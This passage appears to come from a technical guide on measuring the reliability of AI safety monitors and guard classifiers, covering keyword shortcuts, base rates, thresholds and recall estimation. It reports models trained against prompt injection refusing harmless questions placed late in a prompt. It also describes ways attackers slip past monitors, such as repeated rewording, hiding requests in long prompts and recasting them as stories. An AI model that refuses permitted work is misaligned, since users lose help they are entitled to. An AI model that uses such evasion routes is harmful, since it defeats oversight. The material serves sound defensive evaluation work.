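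Schwarz trained probes for five language models on harmful requests from AdvBench and ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The probes' AUC was 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test of harmful and harmless requests, but 0.701 to 0.860 on the matched pairs. With thresholds set on the original kind of data, the probes flagged 94 to 100 per cent of the harmful requests in the pairs, but also 69 to 99 per cent of the harmless ones.

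The probes did learn something about the difference, since they scored the harmful request higher in 83 to 93 per cent of the pairs. But a monitor in use has to apply one threshold to all subjects. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 0.9 and 0.7 in a pair about malware, and 0.6 and 0.4 in a pair about fraud. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request about fraud also flags the harmless one about malware.

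Three other kinds of probe trained on the same data made the opposite mistake. They flagged at most 21 per cent of the harmless partners but caught only 20 to 67 per cent of the harmful requests.

XSTest would not have revealed the false alarms, because Schwarz's main probes flagged at most 1.2 per cent of its harmless prompts. Many of those prompts only share an alarming word with a harmful request, whereas legitimate work on a dangerous subject resembles one much more closely. The probes in *False Sense of Security* flagged 40 to 80 per cent of the same XSTest prompts, so results vary widely between probes even on this easier test.

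Matched pairs can contain shortcuts of their own. When Schwarz trained new classifiers on some of the matched pairs and tested them on others, classifiers that used activations reached AUCs of 0.980 to 0.995, but one that used only words and two-word phrases still reached 0.955. The language models that wrote the pairs may have used recognisable wording for legitimate work, such as mentions of authorisation or research. A builder should therefore run a word-based classifier on the pairs before treating a high score as evidence that the monitor responds to the meaning of a request.

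### Position in the prompt

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied language models trained to resist prompt injections. In the training data, malicious instructions often come late in the prompt. The researchers put two harmless exam questions into one prompt and counted how often each model refused to answer them.

| Model | First question refused | Second question refused |
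|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ training | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign training | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ training | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign training | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Both questions were harmless and came from the same set, which suggests that their position caused the difference. In prompts with five questions, a Mistral model with StruQ training became less likely to answer as the prompt went on. These models refuse requests themselves and are not separate monitors, but a monitor trained on data with the same pattern could learn the same shortcut. An auditor can check for this by swapping the order of harmless passages and counting how many verdicts change.

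The study also tested separate guards on harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. LakeraGuard flagged 58.5 per cent of them, compared with 9.1 per cent of ordinary harmless prompts. The paper attributes such gaps to the trigger words, but its own removal test suggests a smaller effect for LakeraGuard, which still flagged 47.7 per cent of the prompts without those words. The words therefore accounted for about 11 points of the 49-point gap. Removing them lowered ProtectAIv2's rate from 53.9 to 23.8 per cent, a much clearer sign of reliance on keywords.

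### Which harms suffer

A monitor that relies on alarming words tends to miss harms that people express in ordinary language. When a fraudster asks for a friendly email telling customers to confirm their payment details, the request reads like office work. A man who asks how to get his girlfriend to see less of her friends without her noticing may seem to want relationship advice. The words in these requests are common in harmless messages, so they score low in any ranking of words by how strongly they are associated with the harmful label.

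Most of the studies above pool different harms, so they do not measure this effect directly. The SEA-Guard project provides some indirect evidence. Tasawong and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard 8B had an AUPRC of 94.8 on general safety prompts in English, but it scored only 54.2 on the cultural prompts in the same language. Missing cultural knowledge probably explains part of this gap, and AUPRC also depends on the proportion of prompts that are harmful.

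An auditor can measure the effect with a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order. The auditor trains it on the monitor's training data, then computes the monitor's recall separately for the harmful items the classifier recognises and those it misses. In the invented dataset, the monitor caught 150 of the 250 self-harm exchanges. Suppose the classifier recognises 140 of them, and the monitor catches 133 of those but only 17 of the other 110. The monitor's recall is then 95 per cent where individual words are enough to identify the harm and about 15 per cent where they are not. The second group may be harder for any monitor, so the auditor should compare several monitors on it.

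Monitors also flag people who discuss alarming subjects for good reasons. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) examines probes meant to detect help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The probes often flagged scientists' harmless conversations with a chatbot, which can share much of their vocabulary with harmful ones, even though earlier builders had included a good deal of harmless scientific text in the training data. In many probes, a few high-scoring words determine whether a whole conversation is flagged, and better data alone may not correct this.

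### Remedies and their measured effects

| Remedy | Measured effect | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Train on matched pairs | AUC of 0.980 to 0.995 on new pairs (Schwarz) | Word-based classifiers also did well on these pairs |
| Remove items that a bag-of-words classifier finds easy | 13% less training data, with similar performance (SEA-Guard) | No measure of whether reliance on keywords fell |
| Vary the phrasing | No separate measure (SEA-Guard) | A rewording can change the meaning |
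| Subtract the effect of harm-related keywords | Precision rose from 69.2% to 75.0% (*Shortcut Learning in Safety*) | Recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3% |
| Require evidence from several passages | Recall rose by a relative 35.55% at a false positive rate of 1% (He and colleagues) | Little gain on more general high-risk conversations |

The evidence is strongest for matched pairs. In Schwarz's study, classifiers trained on the 70 main pairs also reached AUCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on two other collections of pairs, so they had learned more than the details of one set. However, the same person reviewed all the collections, and language models wrote them from similar instructions. *SafetyPairs* (2025) applies the idea to images by editing unsafe pictures to make them safe. Adding the edited images to training data helped small classifiers learn from few examples. *The Illusion of Intent* also reports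 that paired training helped probes distinguish requests with the same vocabulary, but calls this a preliminary pilot.

The SEA-Guard team filtered the training data with a bag-of-words classifier. In each round, they scored every item, removed the 0.2 per cent that the classifier labelled correctly with the most confidence, and updated the classifier. This reduced the data from 1 million to 870,000 items per language. The finished guard performed about as well as one trained on everything, so the removed items had added little. But removing merely repetitive items would have had the same result. To show that filtering reduces reliance on keywords, the team would have had to compare the two guards on matched pairs or edited prompts. Filtering could also leave the guard with too few examples of openly harmful requests.

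The same team had a language model reword each prompt several times while keeping the reply fixed, then discarded rewordings that changed the meaning. This should help a guard judge the reply instead of the wording of the prompt. It would not remove cues that remain after rewording, such as the link between refusals and "harmless" labels that Feng and colleagues found.

The keyword subtraction in the table needs no new training. Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps the keywords. They ran WildGuard on the shuffled prompt and subtracted part of its score from the original prompt's score. Removing the influence of words linked to harm reduced false alarms but caused more misses, while removing the influence of words linked to safety did the reverse. F1 never rose by more than 1.2 points. Many of WildGuard's correct decisions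 evidently depended on the same words as its mistakes.

He and colleagues changed a probe to average the scores of the eight highest-scoring short stretches of text in a conversation, so one alarming term is not enough to trigger it. They also penalised uneven scores on harmless conversations during training. This suits long conversations, such as those in the weapons data, which averaged about 3,000 tokens. But a monitor that requires repeated evidence might miss a harm that takes only one sentence. Kramár and colleagues redesigned their probes for cyberattacks to try to avoid this problem.

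### When a cue is legitimate evidence

A monitor should give weight to some cues associated with harm, because it would have little evidence to judge by if it ignored them all. For example, text from an untrusted source is more likely to contain an attack, and a tool that deletes files can do more damage than one that reads them.

The tag in AgentDojo shows how much weight a cue can justify. It appears in all of the unsafe steps and 37 per cent of the safe ones, so its presence multiplies the odds that a step is unsafe by 1/0.37, or about 2.7, and raises the probability from 29 to 52 per cent. That justifies checking a step with the tag more closely, but a guard that blocked every such step would stop 37 per cent of the safe ones. The guard should base its decision on other evidence, such as whether the agent's action matches what the user asked for.

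TS-Guard seems to use more than the tool's name to judge risk. In AgentHarm-Traj, Demirkiran and Ernstberger found 16 groups of steps in which the agent used the same tool with the same inputs, but some steps were labeled "safe" and others "unsafe". On a scale from 0 to 1, TS-Guard's average risk score was 0.92 for the unsafe steps and 0.41 for the safe ones.

Even a legitimate cue can stop being useful when the setting changes. AgentDojo's developers put the tag in their attack templates, and another system may mark outside text differently or not at all. Before relying on a cue, a builder should check that the monitor will receive it in use and that it still predicts harm there. The builder should also test the monitor on harmless items with the cue and harmful items without it, and measure the error rate for each group separately.

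## Judging whether a test resembles deployment

A monitor can avoid shortcuts and do well on unfamiliar datasets but still fail in use, because live traffic differs from benchmarks in several ways at once. This difference is called deployment shift, and an out-of-distribution test reproduces only some of it.

| What changes | Example | Does a typical OOD test reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Topics and formats | Users paste in whole documents, but the test has single questions | Partly, for the topics and formats in the chosen dataset |
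| Mix of harms | Fraud is the most common harm in use and the rarest in the test | Seldom, because the mix comes from another dataset and not from traffic |
| Prevalence | One message in 1,000 is harmful instead of one in two | Seldom, because most tests contain many harmful items |
| Policy | The operator adds a rule against medical advice | Only by accident, if the other dataset's labels follow a similar rule |
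| People who adapt | A blocked user rewords a request until it gets through | No, because the test items never change |

Even leaving out one dataset at a time measures only a static shift, as Fomin acknowledges.

A builder can test a policy change directly by relabelling the test items under the new rule. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a method for adding an operator's rule to a guard that was not trained on it. With this method, the guards followed the operators' policies better in all six cases tested, and the method caught up to 81 per cent of the unsafe items that a guard had let through. Labels that ignored the new rule would have counted many of those items as harmless.

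Adaptation is harder to test, because recall on a fixed set of attacks measures the chance of catching a single attempt, not an attacker who makes many. If each attempt has an independent 20 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. Kramár and colleagues found that persistence alone works well. When they had a language model rewrite harmful requests to get past a monitor, repeating the first step worked better than letting the model learn from its failures over several turns. They also say that their probes do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. An operator can respond to repeated flags from one account, but a test made of separate prompts does not measure how well that works.

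### Another mix of harms

If a builder knows the recall for each harm, correcting for a different mix takes one line of arithmetic. Let q_k be harm k's share of the harmful traffic and R_k the monitor's recall on it. Pooled recall in use is then

$$R = \sum_k q_k R_k$$

The table applies this to the invented dataset, with traffic in which fraud and self-harm are much more common.

| Harm (invented data) | Recall | Share of harmful test cases | Share of harmful traffic | Contribution to recall in use |
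|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | 95% | 60% | 15% | 14.25 points |
| Violence | 90% | 34% | 5% | 4.5 points |
| Self-harm | 60% | 5% | 30% | 18 points |
| Fraud | 20% | 1% | 50% | 10 points |
| All harms | | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |

Pooled recall falls from 90.8 to 46.8 per cent, even though the monitor is no worse at detecting any of the four harms. The test score was high mainly because 94 per cent of the harmful test cases belonged to the two kinds the monitor detects well.

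The new figure is also much less certain. The fraud recall comes from 10 detections in 50 cases, with a 95 per cent interval of about 11 to 33 per cent. That uncertainty has little effect on pooled recall when fraud is 1 per cent of the harmful cases, but when fraud is half of them, it alone means pooled recall could be anywhere from about 42 to 53 per cent. A builder who expects a harm to be common in use therefore needs more test cases of it, even if it was rare in the sources.

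The calculation assumes that recall on each harm stays the same in deployment, which may be too optimistic. If the test's fraud cases are requests for phishing emails and the real ones are mostly fake invoices, recall on fraud could change. A builder who does not know the mix of harms at all can say only that pooled recall lies between the lowest and highest recall for a single harm, here 20 and 95 per cent.

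### Far fewer harmful cases

Changing the prevalence leaves recall and the false positive rate alone, provided the harmful and harmless cases themselves stay similar. But it can transform precision. If r is recall, f the false positive rate and π the prevalence, precision is

$$P = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Take a monitor with a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 3 per cent, and give it 100,000 messages.

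| Prevalence | Harmful messages | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50,000 | 45,000 | 1,500 | 96.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 2,700 | 76.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 2,970 | 23.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 2,997 | 2.9% |

Nearly every flag is correct on the balanced test, but when one message in 1,000 is harmful, about 33 of every 34 flags are false alarms. F1 falls from 93 to 6 per cent. AUC stays the same, so an auditor who sees only the AUC would have no warning of the false alarms.

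*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a similar example for defences against deception. It recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, because operators seldom know the true rate. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as payments, where attacks make up a larger share of cases.

Real traffic shows the same effect. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran several guards on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users of language models. Reviewers then judged each guard's flags against that guard's own categories. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

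| Guard | Prompts flagged | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B v1.1 | 85 | 66 | 77.65% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 31.55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 13.62% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 11.36% |

Qwen3Guard flagged nearly seven times as many prompts as Bielik Guard for the same number of correct flags. But Bielik Guard had an advantage, since its makers ran the comparison and had trained it partly on prompts from Polish users. The reviewers read only the prompts that at least one guard had flagged, so nobody knows how many harmful prompts every guard missed, and the study gives no recall for this traffic.

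*Baszta* (2026), which describes another Polish classifier, explains why these results can conflict with benchmark rankings. In one of its test sets 43.7 per cent of the items are harmful, and in the other all of them are. A guard that flags many prompts does well on such tests but can still have very low precision on real prompts. The paper concludes that guards' ranking on one kind of test does not carry over to the other kind.

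### Why benchmark thresholds transfer badly

A threshold that suits a balanced test is usually far too low for live traffic. Suppose a monitor's scores are accurate probabilities on a test where half the messages are harmful. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a message is harmful. If only 1 in 1,000 live messages is harmful and nothing else changes, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of 0.9 per cent. An operator who wants to flag messages with at least a 20 per cent chance of being harmful would have to raise the threshold from 0.2 to 0.996.

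At such strict settings, the test may have too few harmless items to measure the false positive rate precisely. If the monitor flags 5 of the 5,000 harmless exchanges in the invented dataset, the measured rate is 0.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.04 to 0.23 per cent. For a million harmless exchanges, that interval corresponds to about 430 to 2,300 false alarms.

The choice of harmless items also affects where a monitor's threshold is set. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7 per cent of harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks. A threshold set only on ordinary prompts could block many security professionals, while one set only on the difficult questions would be higher than ordinary traffic requires. Matched pairs cannot show how to weight the two kinds of prompt because, as Schwarz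 notes, they do not show how often legitimate requests about dangerous subjects occur in natural traffic.

Every threshold also reflects a judgment about how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on the difficult harmless prompts. When they initially gave missed attacks a weight of 1, the selected probe missed 16.7 per cent of short attacks and flagged 0.2 per cent of ordinary short prompts. Under the final weights, those rates were 8.6 and 0.7 per cent.

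A threshold change can appear to improve a monitor on traffic while making it worse on a benchmark. Wróbel and colleagues corrected an early version of their smaller guard that overreacted to content about crime. On the random user prompts, the false positive rate fell from 1.20 to 0.63 per cent and precision rose by ten points. On a set of 520 toxic prompts, 97 per cent of them about crime, recall fell from 70.2 to 55.7 per cent. The researchers attribute the whole difference to the threshold, but the AUC on that set also fell slightly, and changing the threshold alone would not cause that. An operator who looked only at the traffic results would not have noticed that the guard now missed more requests for help with crime.

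It is safer to set the threshold on a recent random sample of the operator's own traffic and then measure recall on each harm at that threshold. Setting the threshold this way takes few labels because the share of random traffic that the monitor flags is an upper limit on the share it flags wrongly. When harm is rare, the two shares are close at a typical threshold, since nearly all flags are false alarms.

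### Production data at OpenAI in 2022

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a moderation model before the release of ChatGPT. Models and traffic have changed since, but the paper is still unusually informative about rare harms in real use. Of the user prompts sampled, 0.04 per cent involved self-harm and 0.017 per cent involved hateful threats. At those rates, a random sample would need about 125,000 prompts to contain 50 cases of self-harm, and nearly 300,000 to contain 50 hateful threats.

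The team therefore used active learning, in which the current model's scores help determine what people label next. The model scored a large random sample of production traffic. People then labelled some prompts chosen at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. In an experiment, each round selected about 2,000 prompts from 500,000. Random selection gave a self-harm rate of 0.09 per cent, or about 2 cases per round, while active learning gave 1.85 per cent, or about 37.

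The researchers trained models on three collections to see how much production data helped, then scored them on production traffic by area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The first collection had about 90,000 public examples, the second added 69,000 synthetic examples to the first, and the third added 60,000 labelled production examples to the second.

| Harm | Public data | With synthetic data | With production data |
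|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The quantity of data is unlikely to explain the gains, because the synthetic examples were more numerous but improved self-harm detection much less. Production prompts were usually much longer than the public texts, which often came from Twitter or Wikipedia. The production prompts were also labeled under OpenAI's own policy, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two advantages. The self-harm scores may also be imprecise, because the validation set of about 5,500 production prompts contained only about five self-harm cases if it was a random sample.

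Active learning can also miss harms that the model confidently scores as harmless. Examples of these harms can enter the training data only through the random part of the sample, where they may be too rare to appear. The high-scoring and uncertain prompts improve detection of harms that the model already partly recognises.

### Newer tests on realistic traffic

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic data to detect high-stakes conversations, then tested them on material closer to real use, including medical notes, mental health conversations and records of tool use. Average AUC on these tests was above 0.91. But they balanced each dataset, had GPT-4o label it, and removed cases that GPT-4o marked as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. Live traffic includes ambiguous cases, so the tests were probably easier than deployment in that respect.

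If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, only about 4 per cent of the flags from the researchers' best probe would be correct at the strict threshold where it caught 43 per cent of high-stakes conversations. Such conversations may well be more common, because they include ordinary requests for medical or financial advice. The researchers suggest using the probe at a looser threshold as a first filter before a stronger monitor. They also found that adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes, so an operator who can label even a little traffic has good reason to do so.

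Google DeepMind's tests resembled deployment more closely in some ways. Kramár and colleagues took harmless prompts from real traffic, with personal information removed, and used one Google product for training and another for testing. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash given a written prompt.

| Test data | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
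|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

A builder who tested only short prompts would have found the linear probe slightly worse than the others, without learning that it missed nearly every attack in long prompts. The redesigned probes were meant to solve this averaging problem.

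The attacks were less realistic than the harmless prompts. Security experts curated the short attacks, while the researchers made the long ones by inserting harmful requests into large amounts of code, and generated the multi-turn conversations. Real attackers may hide requests in other ways. Google's evidence about false alarms is therefore closer to deployment than its evidence about recall. The paper reports that the work informed probes now in production, but gives no recall for them on live traffic.

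Anthropic's evidence has a similar gap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that its system refused 0.05 per cent of production traffic. Wrong refusals cannot exceed that share, so the figure is good evidence that false alarms are rare, but it does not measure how much harmful traffic got through. For that, the researchers relied on more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, which tests the system against people who adapt, but covers only the recruited testers and the harms those testers tried. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The stronger classifier cannot correct the probe's misses because it never receives those exchanges.

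OpenAI has used past traffic to study its models rather than its monitors. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from an earlier deployment, removed identifying details, had a candidate model write the next reply, and estimated how often it misbehaved. A builder could also test a monitor on such replies. The test would reproduce the topics and formats of past traffic, but not how users would respond to a new monitor.

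Public conversations can partly replace private ones. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog reports that rates of bad model behaviour on WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations, predicted production rates to within a factor of about 11 in 95 per cent of cases. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a very rare one, but not to set a threshold. If an estimated prevalence of 1 in 1,000 could be 11 times too high or too low, the precision of the monitor in the prevalence table could be anywhere from 0.3 to 25 per cent. OpenAI also used the same detection system on both sets of conversations, so any kind of misbehaviour the system misses would be missing from both rates.

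### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders cannot recompute most of these results. OpenAI withheld its 2022 production test set for privacy and legal reasons, and its newer post gives only aggregate rates. Outsiders also cannot randomly sample the traffic that Google's and Anthropic's monitors allowed. They can send test prompts to a product, but a refusal may come from the monitor or the model behind it, and the company may change either without notice.

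Even for social media, regulation has not solved this problem. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that this wording lets a company choose a flattering measure. Their ten-keyword filter was nearly 95 per cent accurate on about 1.7 million news comments, but it found only a third of the 5.9 per cent that were toxic. They propose that platforms report precision and recall instead.

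An auditor without access to a company's traffic can still ask how the company sampled the cases behind each figure, whether anyone labelled unflagged traffic, and how many harmful cases of each kind the labelling found. A company that has labelled only flagged messages can report precision but does not know its recall.

### Estimating recall after release

To estimate recall, an operator has to label random samples of both flagged and unflagged messages. The flagged sample gives the precision, and multiplying that by the number of flags gives the number of harmful messages caught. The unflagged sample gives an estimate of the number missed. Recall is the number caught divided by the sum of the two.

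The second sample needs more labels than the first. Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 to within 20 per cent of its value, with 95 per cent confidence, takes 95,941 random labels. Harm is even rarer among the messages that a good monitor leaves unflagged. The monitor in the prevalence table misses 10 of 100 harmful messages, so about 1 in 9,700 unflagged messages is harmful. By the same formula, estimating that rate equally precisely takes more than 900,000 labels.

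Stratified sampling reduces the cost. The operator divides unflagged messages into groups, or strata, by their score, labels a random sample from each, and weights the results by the size of each stratum:

$$\hat p = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h$$

Here N_h is the number of messages in stratum h, N is the total number of unflagged messages, and p̂_h is the harmful share of the sample from stratum h. Suppose a monitor catches 2,000 harmful messages in a month and leaves a million messages unflagged.

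| Score (invented data) | Unflagged messages | Labelled | Harmful in sample | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 270 |
| Low | 900,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

The monitor missed an estimated 770 harmful messages, so its recall is 2,000 of 2,770, or 72 per cent. A simple random sample of 4,000 unflagged messages would have contained only about three harmful ones.

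Most of the uncertainty is in the bottom row. The sample of 2,000 messages contained no harm, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In a stratum of 900,000 messages, that rate would mean 1,350 more missed messages and a recall of 49 per cent. The monitor is also most confident about these messages, so they would probably include any harm it has never learned to recognise. Labelling only messages near the threshold would save effort but overlook the harms that the monitor is worst at detecting.

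Wei and colleagues recommend strata of equal size and a small pilot sample from each. The operator then gives more labels to large strata and to those with more variation:

$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h \sigma_h}{\sum_k N_k \sigma_k}$$

where n is the total number of labels and σ_h the standard deviation of the labels in stratum h. If a pilot finds no harm, the estimated deviation is zero and the stratum would get no further labels. To avoid this, they add one imaginary harmful case and one imaginary harmless case to each pilot. In their simulations, the best choices saved up to half the labels.

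A poor classifier makes the strata less useful but does not bias the estimated number of misses, because people still decide which sampled messages are harmful. An operator can therefore also sort messages with a second monitor trained on different data. Messages that the first monitor scores low and the second scores high should go in their own stratum.

The researchers applied the method to personal attacks in six Reddit communities. Estimated recall ranged from 10 per cent in a politics forum to 84 per cent in a legal advice forum. Both figures cover human and automated moderation together, and both are upper limits because the researchers had to assume that every removed comment was a personal attack. The paper's interval for the legal forum, 81 to 86 per cent, also looks too narrow. The estimated rate of remaining attacks there, 1.5 per cent, corresponds to 6 of the 400 labelled comments,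 and a simple interval for that proportion would allow a recall of roughly 70 to 92 per cent.

Recall is also a ratio of estimated numbers, so an estimate of it can be biased even when those numbers come from proper random samples, as *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) notes in a study of document search. The operator should therefore publish the counts in each stratum along with the final percentage.

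Between these estimates, an operator can use an alarm to look for new harms. *Regime-Conditional Verification* tested such an alarm by adding a single unfamiliar kind of harm to a stream of WildGuardMix items that Llama Guard 3 was checking. The harm's share rose steadily from zero to 30 per cent over 19,000 items. In 90 runs without added harm, the alarm went off 14 times. A new kind of fraud might never reach 1 per cent of real traffic, so an alarm that works in this test could still miss it.

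### An interval for each harm

A pooled interval can be narrow while recall on a rare harm is almost unknown, so the builder should report an interval for each harm. The Wilson interval suits small samples and recalls near 0 or 100 per cent:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the measured recall, n is the number of harmful cases, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. If a monitor detects 45 of 50 cases, its measured recall is 90 per cent and the interval is 79 to 96 per cent. If it detects 450 of 500, the interval is 87 to 92 per cent. A monitor that detects all 50 of 50 cases could still have a true recall of 93 per cent.

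The lower end of the confidence interval is the useful number for an operator deciding whether a monitor is good enough. If one monitor detects 45 of 50 fraud cases and another detects 48, their intervals overlap, and the difference could easily be chance. Oblakov and colleagues give Wilson intervals for the small test set they kept back until their guard was final, but only single figures for their other results.

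The formula assumes that the cases are a simple random sample of one harm, so it does not apply directly to the weighted estimates from stratified sampling. For those estimates, the operator can resample the labelled messages within each stratum many times, recompute recall each time and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. If a stratum's sample contains no harmful messages, resampling will never produce any, so the operator should report the upper limit for that stratum separately. Neither interval accounts for wrong labels or for changes in traffic since the sample was taken.

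### Private conversations and harms nobody reports

Sampling unflagged traffic requires someone to read conversations that are nearly all harmless. Operators can limit the intrusion by masking personal details, as OpenAI did in 2022, restricting access to the sample, and deleting it after labelling. But masking can remove the evidence. A request to find out when a woman leaves her office looks different if the reviewer can see that the user has asked about the same woman every day for a month.

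Some operators may not be allowed to read messages at all. They could ask users to volunteer conversations, although people planning fraud are unlikely to take part. They could also have a language model label the sample without showing it to anyone, but a harmful conversation that both the model and the monitor miss would count as harmless.

User reports cost less and intrude less, but they cover only harms that somebody notices and wants to report. A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write a convincing fake invoice has no reason to complain, and the victim never sees the conversation. A teenager may not report a companion chatbot that is gradually turning them against their friends, because they may believe only the chatbot understands them. If users report 40 of 1,000 harmful replies and the monitor flagged 36 of those 40, its recall on reported harm is 90 per cent, even if it missed all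 of the other 960.

To look for harms that a monitor may miss, an operator can ask people who deal with the consequences elsewhere, such as bank fraud teams, teachers and crisis counsellors, to describe recent cases. The benchmark builder can then write test conversations based on those cases and send them through the live system from test accounts. The results measure the monitor's recall on the test conversations, but not how common the harm is.

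Reviewers of random traffic also need a box for anything that seems wrong but fits no category in the taxonomy. Without one, they will label an unlisted harm "harmless", and the builder will lose a chance to find it.
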